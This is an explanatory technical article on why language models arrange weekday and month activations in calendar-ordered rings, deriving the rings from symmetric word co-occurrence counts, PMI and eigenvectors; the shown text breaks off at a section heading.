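# Predicting the day-of-week and month rings in language models from word co-occurrence counts

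## The rings, and the claim that word counts explain them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. For each word in its input, it computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation vector, and revises it layer by layer. In several language models, when the activation vectors for the seven days of the week are projected onto two suitable directions, they lie around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. The vectors for the twelve months do the same, with December next to January. Nobody designed the models to do this. A theory from 2026 attributes the circles to how often calendar words occur near one another in the text the models learn from.

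*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported both circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and also in Llama 3 8B while the model worked on calendar sums. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim re-examined the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. They put each day into twenty sentence patterns, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and averaged the activations for each day. The shortest closed tour through the seven averages visits the days in calendar order. They computed the tour in the full activation space, so the order does not depend on the choice of a plane.

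Here, "ring" means the closed, roughly circular arrangement of the seven day vectors or twelve month vectors, and "weekday" means any of the seven days, including Saturday and Sunday. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring days are between 44 and 60 degrees apart, while even spacing would put them 51.4 degrees apart. Calling the arrangement a ring implies nothing about the gaps between the points. Gupta and colleagues argue that the gaps are empty, and that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

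### Activations, principal components and the Gram matrix

All the models named so far are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector for each token from the first layer to the last. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running vector is called the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, it has 2,304 numbers.

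Researchers can't plot 2,304 dimensions, so they use principal component analysis to find the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variation, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all earlier ones. A ring takes up two components, one for each axis of its plane.

The ring need not lie in the top two principal components. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences that named both an hour and a weekday. The first component, with 19.5% of the variance, varied almost exclusively with the hour, and the weekday ring lay in the second and third, with 13.5% and 11.5%. Engels and colleagues found their clearest circles in GPT-2 and Mistral mostly in components two and three, because the first tracked the overall intensity of the signal. On their calendar sums, however, the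 ring filled the top two components at many layers. A reader who plots only the first two components can therefore miss a ring. Searching through many planes carries the opposite risk, because one of them may show a ring by chance.

A second tool, the Gram matrix, avoids the need to choose a plane. It is the table of all pairwise inner products in a set of vectors, so for twelve months it has twelve rows and twelve columns. The inner product of two vectors, found by multiplying them number by number and adding the results, is large when the vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they are more than a right angle apart. The Gram matrix therefore determines every length and angle in the set, and so its whole shape, except for how that shape is rotated or mirrored. Its size doesn't depend on how many numbers each vector contains, so it can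 be used to compare a language model with a much simpler system.

If the twelve months form a perfect ring, each entry of their Gram matrix depends only on the interval between the two months. For months equally spaced on a circle of radius 1 and measured from its centre, the inner product is cos 30° (about 0.87) at one step apart, 0 at three steps and −1 at six. January and February therefore have the same inner product as August and September. Under the theory, this is the pattern to look for in the text.

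### Word vectors, co-occurrence and PMI

Word vectors are older than today's language models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, a program that uses a large body of text (a corpus) to give each word one vector, which stays the same in every sentence. The idea behind such methods, that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris.

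A word's "company" can be measured with co-occurrence counts, which record how often each pair of words falls together inside a fixed-length window as it moves through the corpus. These counts are misleading by themselves because a common word co-occurs often with nearly everything. For example, "the" appears near "January" far more often than "February" does, which has little to do with the calendar.

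Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, removes the effect of sheer frequency. It compares how often two words co-occur with how often they would if someone had scattered the words at random:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) · P(b) ) ]

Here P(a, b) is the share of all word pairs in the corpus that consist of a and b, and P(a) and P(b) are the shares for each word alone. With N pairs in total, the same quantity in raw counts is log [ count(a, b) · N / ( count(a) · count(b) ) ].

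Suppose a corpus yields a million pairs, with "January" in 1,000 of them and "February" and "July" in 800 each. If words were paired at random, January would co-occur with each of the other two 0.8 times on average. If January and February co-occur 40 times, the ratio of actual to expected co-occurrences is 50 and the PMI, in natural logarithms, is about 3.9. If January and July co-occur 10 times, the ratio is 12.5 and the PMI is about 2.5. Both values are well above zero because text that mentions one month tends to mention others, so the information about the calendar is in the difference between them.

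PMI is minus infinity for two words that never co-occur, because it is then the logarithm of zero. The 2026 theory therefore uses a closely related quantity, the normalised co-occurrence matrix M*, whose entries stay between −2 and 2.

### From word2vec to the rings

Church and Hanks introduced PMI to language processing in 1990, and word2vec appeared in 2013. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that the two are closely related, though they had looked like different approaches because word2vec is trained and PMI is computed from counts.

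Their argument concerns the most popular form of word2vec, which keeps two vectors for every word, one for its role as the word in focus and one for its role as a neighbour. When the program meets a pair of words in the text, it raises the inner product x of their vectors. For each such pair it also draws some number s of random neighbours and lowers the inner product with those. A frequent pair thus gets many pushes up, and two words that are merely common get many pushes down. Levy and Goldberg asked where the pushes balance. Setting the derivative of the training objective to zero gives

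x = PMI(a, b) − log s

The optimal solution for word2vec therefore reproduces the PMI table minus a constant. This holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair independently. Real word vectors have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so word2vec has to compress the table, and it allows larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones.

None of this work concerned calendars. Engels and colleagues described the rings ten years later, and a model can evidently have them without being able to do calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 had both rings but answered only 8 of 49 weekday problems and 10 of 144 month problems correctly, about what guessing among seven days or twelve months would produce. The obvious explanation had been that the rings help with arithmetic, since adding four months to January means turning a dial by four steps, and small networks trained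 on such sums do form circles. Experiments in Mistral and Llama gave that explanation some support, but GPT-2's results make the training text a natural place to look for the cause.

In February 2026, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues proposed in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (listed by the machine-learning conference ICML as *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations*) that word co-occurrence counts cause the rings. They argue that if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, a condition they call translation symmetry, then a model that compresses the co-occurrence counts must place the months on a ring. The condition requires January and February to co-occur about as strongly as November and December, after adjusting for how common each month is.

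Translation symmetry means that replacing every month with the next one leaves the table of counts unchanged. If the inner products of the vectors reproduce that table, the same replacement must also leave the vectors' shape unchanged. A circle of twelve evenly spaced months satisfies this, because the replacement only rotates it by one twelfth of a turn. Symmetry alone would also allow other shapes, such as twelve points all equally far from one another, or a circle on which consecutive months are five places apart. The months fall in calendar order because months close together in the year co-occur more than months far apart. Compression then keeps the strongest pattern in the table, which is the slow one that rises and falls once a year.

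The proof covers word vectors of the word2vec kind. It does not cover language models, which learn to predict the next token from a long context rather than to reproduce a table of word pairs. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models learned pairwise correlations before more complicated ones, and suggest that later learning builds on a geometry the pair counts have already shaped. This is plausible but has not been derived, so the case for language models rests on measurement. The published test on a language model used months in Gemma 2 2B.

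In that test, the vector for "May", which is both a month and a verb, sits off the circle at every layer when the model is given the word alone. When the word follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades over successive layers. A table of word counts can't make this adjustment because it has only one entry for "May", whatever the context.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) have since derived the month ring again in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, as the simplest case of a theory that also covers musical chords and stars. From a 17-million-word extract of Wikipedia, they found a median step of 31 degrees from one month to the next, against an ideal 30. The average cosine similarity between the predicted positions and the word vectors was 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels. This is good evidence that month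 counts in ordinary text are nearly symmetric, but it is not evidence about language models, because the prediction and the vectors both came from the same counts.

### Order, angle and distance from the centre

A prediction from word counts can get one feature of a ring right and another wrong, so the comparison has to check separately whether the words come in the predicted order around the ring, at the predicted angles, and at the predicted distance from the centre.

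Order is the easiest property to score. A ring has no natural starting point or direction, so rotated and flipped versions count as the same order. That leaves 360 possible orders for the seven weekdays and almost 20 million for the twelve months, so a correct order is very unlikely to be luck. But it only weakly supports the word-count theory, because any theory in which neighbouring days resemble each other would also predict the calendar order.

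Predicting the angles is more demanding, and the result depends on the method. The averaged prediction first replaces all co-occurrences at the same interval with their average. Its ring has even steps by construction, 51.4 degrees for weekdays and 30 for months, so it misses any unevenness in the model's ring. The direct prediction computes the ring from the measured table as it stands. Its steps can be uneven, so it can also be right or wrong about which neighbours are close together. The weekday gaps in Llama differ from even spacing by up to about eight degrees, so there is some unevenness for a direct prediction to explain. Gupta and colleagues measured those gaps but did not predict them from counts, and the count-based predictions by Karkada and colleagues and by Storan and colleagues are for the month ring.

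Distance from the centre is the hardest of the three. The theory derives the ring's radius from the strength of the yearly or weekly pattern in the counts, but the result is in the units of the count table, and a model's activations are on a different scale. Karkada and colleagues report that even for word vectors, their predictions usually miss the absolute size but get the relative sizes of the different patterns about right. The radius inside a model also depends on the token position at which it is measured. Gupta and colleagues found that in ordinary web text, the weekday ring in Llama shrinks to roughly a tenth of its size at the tokens that follow the weekday. A fair comparison therefore has to allow one free scale factor for the whole ring. The remaining checks are whether particular words sit further out or further in than their neighbours, as the counts predict, and whether the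 main ring has the right size relative to the smaller one in the next pair of directions, on which the months go round twice in a year.

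## Counting calendar words and testing the counts for symmetry

The predicted order, angles and radii all come from a small table with a row and a column for each calendar word. The table for the months has 144 entries, and the one for the weekdays has 49. Filling in either table takes a corpus, a rule for when two words count as near each other, and a correction for how common each word is.

### From raw text to M*

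The counts in both published month tables come from text that was first lowercased, stripped of punctuation and split at spaces, so that "January," and "january" become the same word.

Both tables count neighbours up to 16 words away on each side of each word. A neighbour at distance d counts 17 − d, so an adjacent word counts 16 and a word sixteen places away counts 1. Karkada and colleagues took these weights from word2vec, which picks a random window size between 1 and 16 for each word, so close neighbours fall inside the window more often than distant ones. They report that their results do not depend strongly on either the 16-word window or the weights.

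A program then goes through the corpus, and at every occurrence of word a it checks the 16 words before and the 16 after. For each word b among them, it adds the weight to a running total W(a, b). Two occurrences of "Monday" within 16 words of each other must count twice, once from each end. A program that visits each pair only once will make the diagonal entries W(a, a) half as large as they should be.

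The weights on the two sides of a word add up to 272. If a and b occur n(a) and n(b) times in a corpus of N words, and someone scattered them at random, the expected total would be

E(a, b) = 272 · n(a) · n(b) / N

The ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence is R = W / E, and the entry in the normalised co-occurrence matrix is

M* = 2(R − 1) / (R + 1)

M* is the difference between a pair's observed and expected co-occurrence, divided by the average of the two. A pair that co-occurs exactly as often as chance predicts has M* = 0. A pair at three times the chance rate (R = 3) has M* = 1.00, and its PMI, the natural logarithm of R, is 1.10. The difference is larger at R = 20, where M* is 1.81 and PMI is 3.00. M* stays below 2 however large R becomes, and it equals −2 only when R is 0.

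The bounds matter because the next step is to factorise the table, which means finding vectors whose inner products come as close as possible to its entries. The usual measure of closeness is the sum of squared errors, which gives extreme entries great influence. For example, if two rare words each occur ten times in 17 million words and happen to appear side by side once, their R is about 10,000 and their PMI is 9.2. A fitted value of zero for this pair would add 85 to the sum under PMI, but just under 4 under M*. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Levy, Goldberg and Dagan that word vectors fitted to the PMI table by least squares do badly on practical tasks.

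The bounded form, M*, flattens the contrast between near and distant months because calendar words co-occur so often. In the invented example of January, February and July, with R at 50 for the first pair and 12.5 for the second, the PMI values differ by 1.4, while the M* values, 1.92 and 1.70, differ by only 0.22. Karkada and colleagues call M* a very close approximation to PMI, which is true for moderate R. It is less accurate when R is large, so anyone predicting the size of a ring has to say whether they used the PMI table or the M* table.

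### Two published month tables

| | Karkada and colleagues | Storan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | English Wikipedia, November 2023; 3.37 million articles of at least 200 words | text8, the first 100 million bytes of a cleaned English Wikipedia |
| Size | 2.72 billion words | 17.0 million words |
| Vocabulary | the 25,000 commonest words; all others deleted | all words |
| Numbers | kept as numerals, except those with commas or decimal points | spelled out digit by digit |
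| Window and weights | 16 words, 17 − d | 16 words, 17 − d |
| "may" | unfiltered, but left out when computing the axes of the plot | filtered to keep the month |

The windows are the same size in both corpora but cover different amounts of text. The date "5 March 1945" is three words in the larger corpus but six in text8, where it becomes "five march one nine four five", so a window of 16 takes in fewer dates there. Deleting rare words from the larger corpus lets a window cover more of the original text, because the remaining words move closer together. Karkada and colleagues tried leaving gaps where the rare words had been and found that it made no practical difference.

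Corpus size matters more, because small counts are noisy. A typical month name occurs about 3,000 times in text8. For two such names, the formula gives an expected weighted total of 144, or about 17 actual pairs at the average weight of 8.5. Two months that co-occur at three times the chance rate would therefore do so only about 50 times in the whole corpus, and chance alone can easily shift a count of 50 by 7. At the same rates, the 2023 corpus would contain about 8,000 such pairs.

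### What distorts the counts

"May" distorts the counts more than any other month name. Text8 contains it 19,115 times, mostly as a verb, while the other months occur between about 2,800 and 3,650 times each. The verb has no particular tie to the calendar, so it raises the expected count much more than the observed one. Suppose the month May co-occurs with June at 12 times the chance rate (R = 12), which would make M* 1.69. If five out of six uses of "may" are verbs that occur near "june" only at the chance rate, R drops to about 2.8 and M* to 0.95.

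An older study shows that normalising the counts lets the verb "may" distort the position of the month. Louwerse, Raisig and colleagues (2015), in *Time after Time in Words*, drew maps of the months from two kinds of data. One map used the logarithms of raw pair counts from Google's trillion-word Web 1T collection, with no correction for how common each word is, and it correctly placed May among the warm months. The other used Latent Semantic Analysis, an early method that derives word vectors from the paragraphs in which words occur. One axis of that map did little except separate May from the other eleven months.

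Storan and colleagues use a rule to separate the month May from the verb. They keep a "may" if the two words after it are both digits, if the word before it is a digit, or if the word on either side is another month. That leaves 3,129 uses, 16.4% of the total and in line with the other months, and it brings the predicted ring closer to the word vectors. The rule still makes mistakes, such as keeping the verb in "part two may" and dropping the month in "in may the king". It also drops most undated uses of May, while undated uses of neighbouring months such as June stay in the corpus. Because the rule keeps a "may" that is next to another month, the remaining uses probably co-occur with other months a little too often.

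Keeping capital letters would distinguish most uses of the verb "may" from the month, except at the start of a sentence, and would also help with "march" and "august". Other meanings of "march" seem to have little effect on its count in text8. No month other than May occurs more than 3,650 times, so references to armies and protests can't have added much to the total for "march" unless the month itself is unusually rare.

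Abbreviations are harder to count, particularly for weekdays. "Sat", "Sun" and "Wed" become ordinary English words in lower case, and "Mar" and "Jan" are also names. Counting them with the full forms would introduce the same ambiguity as "may", but leaving them out misses the dates in many tables and timetables. Both month tables use only the full names.

Lists and calendars cause a different distortion. In a bare list of the months from January to December, each neighbouring pair gets a weight of 16, but December and January are eleven places apart and get a weight of 6. In a list from Monday to Sunday, the pair at the two ends gets 11. Counts from such lists therefore favour a line over a ring. The link that closes the ring has to come from running prose, in phrases such as "from December to January" or "on Sunday night and Monday morning". A corpus with many tables could produce a ring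 with a gap between December and January simply because of how the tables are formatted.

To estimate how much a table of counts depends on chance, Storan and colleagues cut text8 into 40 consecutive segments of about 425,000 words. They drew 40 segments at random, with replacement, and built a new table from them. They did this 300 times and used the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the error bar. They applied this to the eigenvalues, which set the size of the predicted ring, but the same procedure works for any entry in the table. Drawing whole segments is better than drawing single pairs because pairs occur in clusters, such as the 66 pairs that come from one list of the months. The error bars cover only sampling variation within text8, not how the results would differ for another kind of text.

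### Testing for translation symmetry

Under translation symmetry, every entry at the same interval should be equal. To test this, sort the entries by interval and average each group. The months have seven groups, for intervals from 0 to 6, since seven months forward is five months back. The weekdays have four, for intervals 0 to 3. These averages, taken in order, are the kernel. The share of the table's variance that they explain is

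Σ n(c) · (mean of group c − overall mean)² / Σ (entry − overall mean)²

where n(c) is the number of entries in group c, the upper sum runs over the groups and the lower one over all entries. A value of 1 means perfect symmetry. For the months in text8, Storan and colleagues found 0.87. The remaining 13% must contain some sampling noise, given how few pairs text8 holds, and whatever real differences exist between one part of the year and another. Running the same test on the 2023 corpus would help to separate the two.

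The share of variance explained by the interval averages can overstate the symmetry for two reasons. First, the averages explain some variance even by chance, roughly a tenth in a symmetric table of random numbers for the seven weekdays. Second, the diagonal records how often writers repeat a name, which is unrelated to the interval between different names. If its entries differ sharply from the rest, the averages explain that difference too, which raises the share. It is safer to also compute the share without the diagonal.

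A shuffle test gives a fairer baseline. Storan and colleagues randomly reassigned the chord names in their table of musical chords 2,000 times, and no shuffle explained as much variance as the true arrangement. Seven weekdays have only 360 distinct orders, so a program can try them all. The calendar order always ties with two others, which take the days in steps of two (Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday) or three. Both put exactly the same pairs of days together as the calendar order does, and only the labels of the groups change. The strongest possible result is therefore 3 in 360, or just under 1%. For the months, steps of five tie with the calendar. A high score is thus evidence of symmetry but not of order, which depends on whether the kernel falls as the interval grows.

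For the months in Wikipedia, it does fall. Karkada and colleagues found that M* declines with the interval along a curve that they call a periodised exponential:

C(x) = Σ exp(−|x + 2n| / σ), summed over all whole numbers n

Here x is the interval between two months, on a scale where a year has length 2 and a month has length 1/6. The constant σ, fitted to the data, sets how quickly the association fades. The formula is a sum because an "April" near a "January" may be the April of that year, the year before or the year after, and each possibility contributes its own exponential. With an arbitrary σ of 0.5, the curve is 0.76 for neighbouring months, 0.43 for months three apart and 0.28 for months six apart.

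The curve fits very well except on the diagonal. Karkada and colleagues argue that this error doesn't change the ring's shape, because adding the same amount to every diagonal entry strengthens all patterns in the table by the same amount and so preserves their ranking. This holds only if the twelve diagonal entries are off by about the same amount.

Real-world events can also break the symmetry. The same researchers applied their theory to the names of historical years. It predicts smooth curves, but the actual word vectors trace curves with kinks at the two world wars, which the researchers attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about those wars. A month or weekday that appears in an unusual amount of news could distort a calendar ring in the same way.

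### Weekday counts and the weekend

We found no published M* table for the weekdays. The closest work is a study by Louwerse and colleagues, who counted how often each pair of weekdays appeared within five words of each other in the Web 1T collection. They applied multidimensional scaling, which places strongly associated items close together on a map, to the logarithms of the 49 counts. On a one-dimensional map, the days' positions had a correlation of 0.96 with their order from Monday to Sunday, compared with an average near zero for 50 random orders.

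A map with two axes fitted much better. The first axis again correlated with the order of the days at 0.96, and the second separated Monday to Thursday from Friday to Sunday. This split could reflect a weekend effect that includes Friday, but a ring structure or word frequency could also explain it. Any line through the middle of a ring of days cuts it into two unbroken runs, and this is one of the seven ways to cut the week into runs of four and three. The months in the same study also split into two unbroken runs, October to March and April to September. Word frequency could matter because these are raw counts, so common words score higher with everything, and Friday, Saturday and Sunday are the most common weekday names in each of the samples below.

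The frequency explanation is weaker for the study's second weekday map, which used Latent Semantic Analysis on a different collection of texts. That map showed the same division between Thursday and Friday, even though its similarity measure ignores the length of a word's vector. So the division may be real, but it would depend as much on the other words that appear with each day as on how often the weekdays appear together.

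The correlation of 0.96 is too high for seven points spaced evenly around a circle, whose positions along any single axis can correlate with their order at no more than about 0.8. The raw counts therefore seem to have produced an open arc, with Monday and Sunday at its two ends. Lists that start on Monday would have that effect, particularly with a five-word window, which is too short to hold both ends of a week. Alternatively, Sunday and Monday may really co-occur less than other neighbouring days. Wider windows, such as the 16 words used in the month tables, would help distinguish these explanations.

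Counts of single day names are easier to find, and they are very uneven. *Is Saturday the loneliest day of the week?*, an undated web page, reports 285 Saturdays, 275 Sundays and only 122 Thursdays in two million words of journalism and general non-fiction. In two million words of transcribed speech, Sunday is the most common, with 435 mentions, and Tuesday the least common, with 160. The counts are even more uneven in a tally of English Wikipedia from April 2017. Things Made Thinkable's *What's the most remarkable day of the week?* (2017) found 25,700 Sundays and 5,729 Tuesdays, with Saturday and Sunday together making up half of all day-name mentions. Its total of about 91,000 looks far too low for the whole encyclopaedia, so the proportions may be unreliable too.

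These differences do not by themselves break the symmetry, since M* divides out the frequency of each word, but they can do so indirectly. If many occurrences of "Sunday" in Wikipedia come from names like "Palm Sunday" or "The Sunday Times", which don't make other weekdays more likely to appear nearby, then all six of Sunday's entries with other days will be too low, as happens with "may". A true weekend effect would instead raise the single entry for Saturday and Sunday above the average of the other six neighbouring pairs.

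The expectations here about particular kinds of text are inferences. Encyclopaedias contain broadcasting schedules, bus services and opening hours, so phrases like "Saturday and Sunday" and "Monday to Friday" should be frequent. Monday and Friday are three days apart by the shorter way round, so the second phrase would raise one of the seven entries at that interval and leave the other six unchanged. In news, reporters use the weekday as a date stamp. Language Log's *Weekday verbed* discusses sentences that put the day directly before a past-tense verb, as in "the court Tuesday ruled". It gives a frequency of 67 per million words, with large differences between types of news, and suggests that Reuters house style may be partly responsible. Articles that date events this way mostly mention days close to their own publication, so the kernel for news should fall steeply with the interval. Working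 days may not dominate the news counts, since the sample with 285 Saturdays was partly journalism.

A proper count could use the 49,678 excerpts that Gupta and colleagues took from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, to read activations from Llama. Each excerpt is 16 tokens long and ends in a weekday. Counting the other weekdays in the preceding 15 tokens would give a first table from the same text that produced the activations, though with a window on one side only. The table could show whether the kernel falls as the interval between weekdays grows, but hardly whether it follows the exponential curve of the months, because there are only three intervals to fit and each has only seven pairs of weekdays.

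## Deriving a ring from the counts

A table of counts becomes a ring in two steps. First, training a word2vec-like model produces word vectors whose coordinates are the strongest patterns in M*. This holds for any vocabulary. Second, if the table has translation symmetry, those patterns are sines and cosines of the position in the week or year. This is a standard result in matrix algebra that a reader can check in a spreadsheet.

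### From word2vec to eigenvectors

Levy and Goldberg's result doesn't show which parts of the PMI table the vectors preserve when they have too few dimensions to fit every pair of words. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) worked this out for a close approximation to word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*.

Take two words whose vectors have the inner product x. Word2vec adds a penalty of log(1 + e^−x) each time the pair occurs in the text, and a penalty of log(1 + e^x) each time it draws the pair at random. Near x = 0 both curves are almost parabolas, so the approximation replaces them with log 2 − x/2 + x²/8 and log 2 + x/2 + x²/8. Write P for the pair's actual share of all word pairs and Q for the share that chance alone would give it. With one random pair for each real one, and leaving out constants and a common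 factor of one half, the total penalty for the pair is

P · (x²/4 − x) + Q · (x²/4 + x) = (P + Q)/4 · (x − M*)² + constant

where M* = 2(P − Q) / (P + Q). Dividing the top and bottom by Q turns this into 2(R − 1) / (R + 1), the formula already used for the month tables. So M* is more than a convenient bounded stand-in for PMI. It is the inner product at which the two parabolas balance, as PMI is for the exact word2vec curves.

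The factor (P + Q)/4 gives common pairs more influence than rare ones. Karkada and colleagues cancel it by weighting each pair's penalties by 1/(P + Q). They argue that this resembles word2vec's practice of skipping many occurrences of very common words. Apart from constants, the total penalty is then the sum of (x − M*)² over all pairs of words, so minimizing it is an ordinary least-squares problem. The proof depends on this choice of weights, because nobody knows which compressed version of the table the model learns with arbitrary ones.

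The solution uses eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a symmetric table is a list of numbers v, one for each word, that keeps its proportions when the table multiplies it. The result is λ times v, and λ is the eigenvalue. Every symmetric table is a sum of terms λ · v(a) · v(b), one for each eigenvector, with each v scaled to length 1. Leaving a term out adds λ² to the sum of squared errors. A model with d numbers per word can keep d terms, and by a standard theorem (named after Eckart, Young and Mirsky) it does best to keep those with the largest eigenvalues, provided that these are positive. To reproduce them, the coordinate of word a on component i must be

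√λᵢ · vᵢ(a)

The square root appears because an inner product multiplies two coordinates, one from each word, and √λ times √λ is λ. The solution determines the vectors only up to a rotation or reflection of the whole set.

In the 2025 paper, Karkada and colleagues also derived how training reaches the best solution. If the vectors start small and random, each component grows along an S-shaped curve. It starts growing quickly after a time roughly proportional to 1/λ, so the strongest patterns come first. The derivation for random starting vectors has one gap, which they expect to be able to close. They trained the approximate model on two billion words of Wikipedia and compared it with word2vec. The components grew in much the same way in both, and the finished vectors did about equally well on standard tests. In both models, words like "actress" and "songwriter" moved away from words like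 "mechanism" and "factors" before "religion" and "democracy" moved away from "meters" and "southwest".

M* covers the whole vocabulary, and the months form a 12 × 12 block within it. The rest of the derivation assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce all of M*. The inner products of the month vectors then equal the entries in the month block, so this block alone determines the shape of the ring. With fewer dimensions, the other words in the vocabulary also affect the ring.

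### Why the patterns are sines and cosines

Number the weekdays from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and suppose that the table has perfect translation symmetry, so that every entry at interval d equals the kernel value C(d). Now try a wave as an eigenvector:

v(j) = cos(2πkj/7)

Here j is the day and the frequency k is a whole number, the number of full cycles that the wave completes in a week. To multiply the table by this wave, take the row for some day i and add up each entry times the value of the wave on that day. Day i itself contributes C(0) · cos(2πki/7). The other six days form three pairs, one day d steps ahead of i and one d steps behind. Both have the same entry C(d), so together they contribute

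C(d) · [cos(2πk(i + d)/7) + cos(2πk(i − d)/7)] = 2 · C(d) · cos(2πkd/7) · cos(2πki/7)

by the school identity for the sum of two cosines. Every contribution contains cos(2πki/7), the wave's own value on day i. The table has therefore multiplied the wave by a single number, the same for every day:

λ(k) = C(0) + 2 · [C(1) · cos(2πk/7) + C(2) · cos(4πk/7) + C(3) · cos(6πk/7)]

This is the eigenvalue at frequency k. A sine wave of the same frequency goes through the same steps and has the same eigenvalue.

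The waves come in pairs because of this symmetry. Shifting a cosine wave by one day turns it into a mixture of the cosine and the sine. The same shift leaves the table unchanged, so the shifted wave must have the same eigenvalue as the original. The cosine and sine are therefore independent patterns that share an eigenvalue, and they form the two axes of a plane.

A wave that takes the values cos(2πkj/7) on the seven days has squared length 7/2, so scaling it to length 1 means multiplying by √(2/7). With the factor √λ from training, day j has the coordinates

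√(2λ(k)/7) · cos(2πkj/7) and √(2λ(k)/7) · sin(2πkj/7)

These points lie on a circle of radius √(2λ(k)/7), and each day is k × 51.4 degrees further around it than the day before. Storan and colleagues write the radius as √λ, omitting the factor √(2/n), where n is the number of words. All rings from the same table share that factor, so omitting it changes their absolute sizes but not their relative sizes.

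Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 give three rings. Frequency 4 adds no new ring because, sampled at only seven days, its cosine takes the same values as that of frequency 3. The three rings use six of the seven dimensions, and the seventh belongs to k = 0, a pattern with the same value for every day. Subtracting the average of the seven vectors, as principal component analysis does, removes that pattern and leaves the rings unchanged.

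The twelve months have five rings, one constant and one coordinate left over. The formula is

λ(k) = C(0) + 2 · [C(1) · cos(2πk/12) + … + C(5) · cos(10πk/12)] + (−1)^k · C(6)

C(6) appears only once because six months forward and six months back are the same month. The leftover coordinate belongs to k = 6, where the wave alternates between +1 and −1. Shifting this wave by a month only changes its sign, so there is no second wave to pair with it and form a circle. The coordinate places January, March, May, July, September and November on one side of the centre and the other six months on the opposite side, all at a distance of √(λ(6)/12).

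Storan and colleagues extend the argument to other symmetries, such as transposing and inverting musical chords or rotating a sphere. For these symmetries, more general functions replace the sines and cosines.

### A worked week

The following weekday kernel is invented, with values chosen to fall as the interval grows: C(0) = 1.0, C(1) = 0.6, C(2) = 0.3 and C(3) = 0.2. At k = 1 the three cosines are 0.623, −0.223 and −0.901, so

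λ(1) = 1.0 + 2 · (0.6 · 0.623 − 0.3 · 0.223 − 0.2 · 0.901) = 1.254

The other two frequencies use the same cosines in a different order.

| Frequency k | Eigenvalue | Radius | Angle from one day to the next | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.254 | 0.60 | 51.4° | 66% |
| 2 | 0.442 | 0.36 | 102.9° | 23% |
| 3 | 0.204 | 0.24 | 154.3° | 11% |

In the first plane, Monday is at (0.60, 0), Tuesday at (0.37, 0.47) and Wednesday at (−0.13, 0.58). Sunday is the mirror image of Tuesday, at (0.37, −0.47). Monday's angle is arbitrary because the ring's two eigenvalues are equal, so a program may return any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane.

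Two checks will catch most programming errors. First, the eigenvalues must add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is 7. The constant pattern has eigenvalue 1.0 + 2 · (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 3.2, and the three pairs add the remaining 3.8. Second, the inner products must reproduce the kernel. For neighbouring days, the three rings contribute 0.223, −0.028 and −0.052, and the constant contributes 3.2/7, or 0.457, for a total of 0.600.

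A third of the variance is outside the first ring, so the seven vectors don't lie in a plane. If one axis of the second ring is plotted as height, the points rise and fall twice around the first ring, like the edge of a saddle. Karkada and colleagues plotted the months this way in their 2026 paper and named the shape after Pringles crisps.

### When the leading ring is not in calendar order

Each ring has a fixed order, and only the ring at k = 1 follows the calendar. At k = 2, consecutive days are 102.9 degrees apart, and the order around the circle is Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. At k = 3, it is Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday. For the months, some of the higher frequencies divide evenly into twelve, which puts several months at the same point. At k = 2, consecutive months are 60 degrees apart, so July, six steps after January,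 lands on the same point as January. The twelve months therefore occupy only six points at k = 2, four at k = 3 and three at k = 4.

Translation symmetry alone does not determine which frequency dominates. If the invented kernel is rearranged so that days three apart co-occur most, with C(1) = 0.3, C(2) = 0.2 and C(3) = 0.6, the table is just as symmetric as before, but the eigenvalue of 1.254 now belongs to k = 2. The calendar ring shrinks to a radius of 0.24 and moves to the last two of the six components, so a plot of the first two would show the days out of order. Timetables for classes that meet on Mondays and Thursdays or on Tuesdays and Fridays would push the counts in this direction.

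For weekdays the exact conditions are short. The ring at k = 1 is larger than the ring at k = 2 if

0.555 · C(1) + 0.445 · C(2) > C(3)

and larger than the ring at k = 3 if

C(1) > 0.555 · C(2) + 0.445 · C(3)

A kernel meets both conditions if it falls at least once and never rises as the interval grows from 1 to 3. C(0) cancels out of both conditions.

The same rule holds for the months, where the kernel must fall somewhere between intervals 1 and 5. This follows because the falling kernel can be built from flat blocks, each equal to 1 up to some interval and 0 beyond it. For every block, the eigenvalue at k = 1 is at least as large as at any higher frequency, so the same is true for a sum of blocks.

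A falling kernel is sufficient but not necessary, and the margin can be wide. In the original invented week, C(3) could rise from 0.2 to about 0.46 before k = 2 overtook k = 1. The phrase "Monday to Friday" could not raise C(3) that far by itself. C(3) is the average of the seven entries at interval 3, so the single entry for Monday and Friday would have to reach 2.0 or slightly more, which is the top of the range for M*.

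The order of the smaller rings depends on how the kernel falls. The ring at k = 2 is larger than the ring at k = 3 if C(2) is less than 0.445 · C(1) + 0.555 · C(3), which requires a kernel that drops steeply at first and then levels off, as exponential decay does.

### The formula for exponential decay

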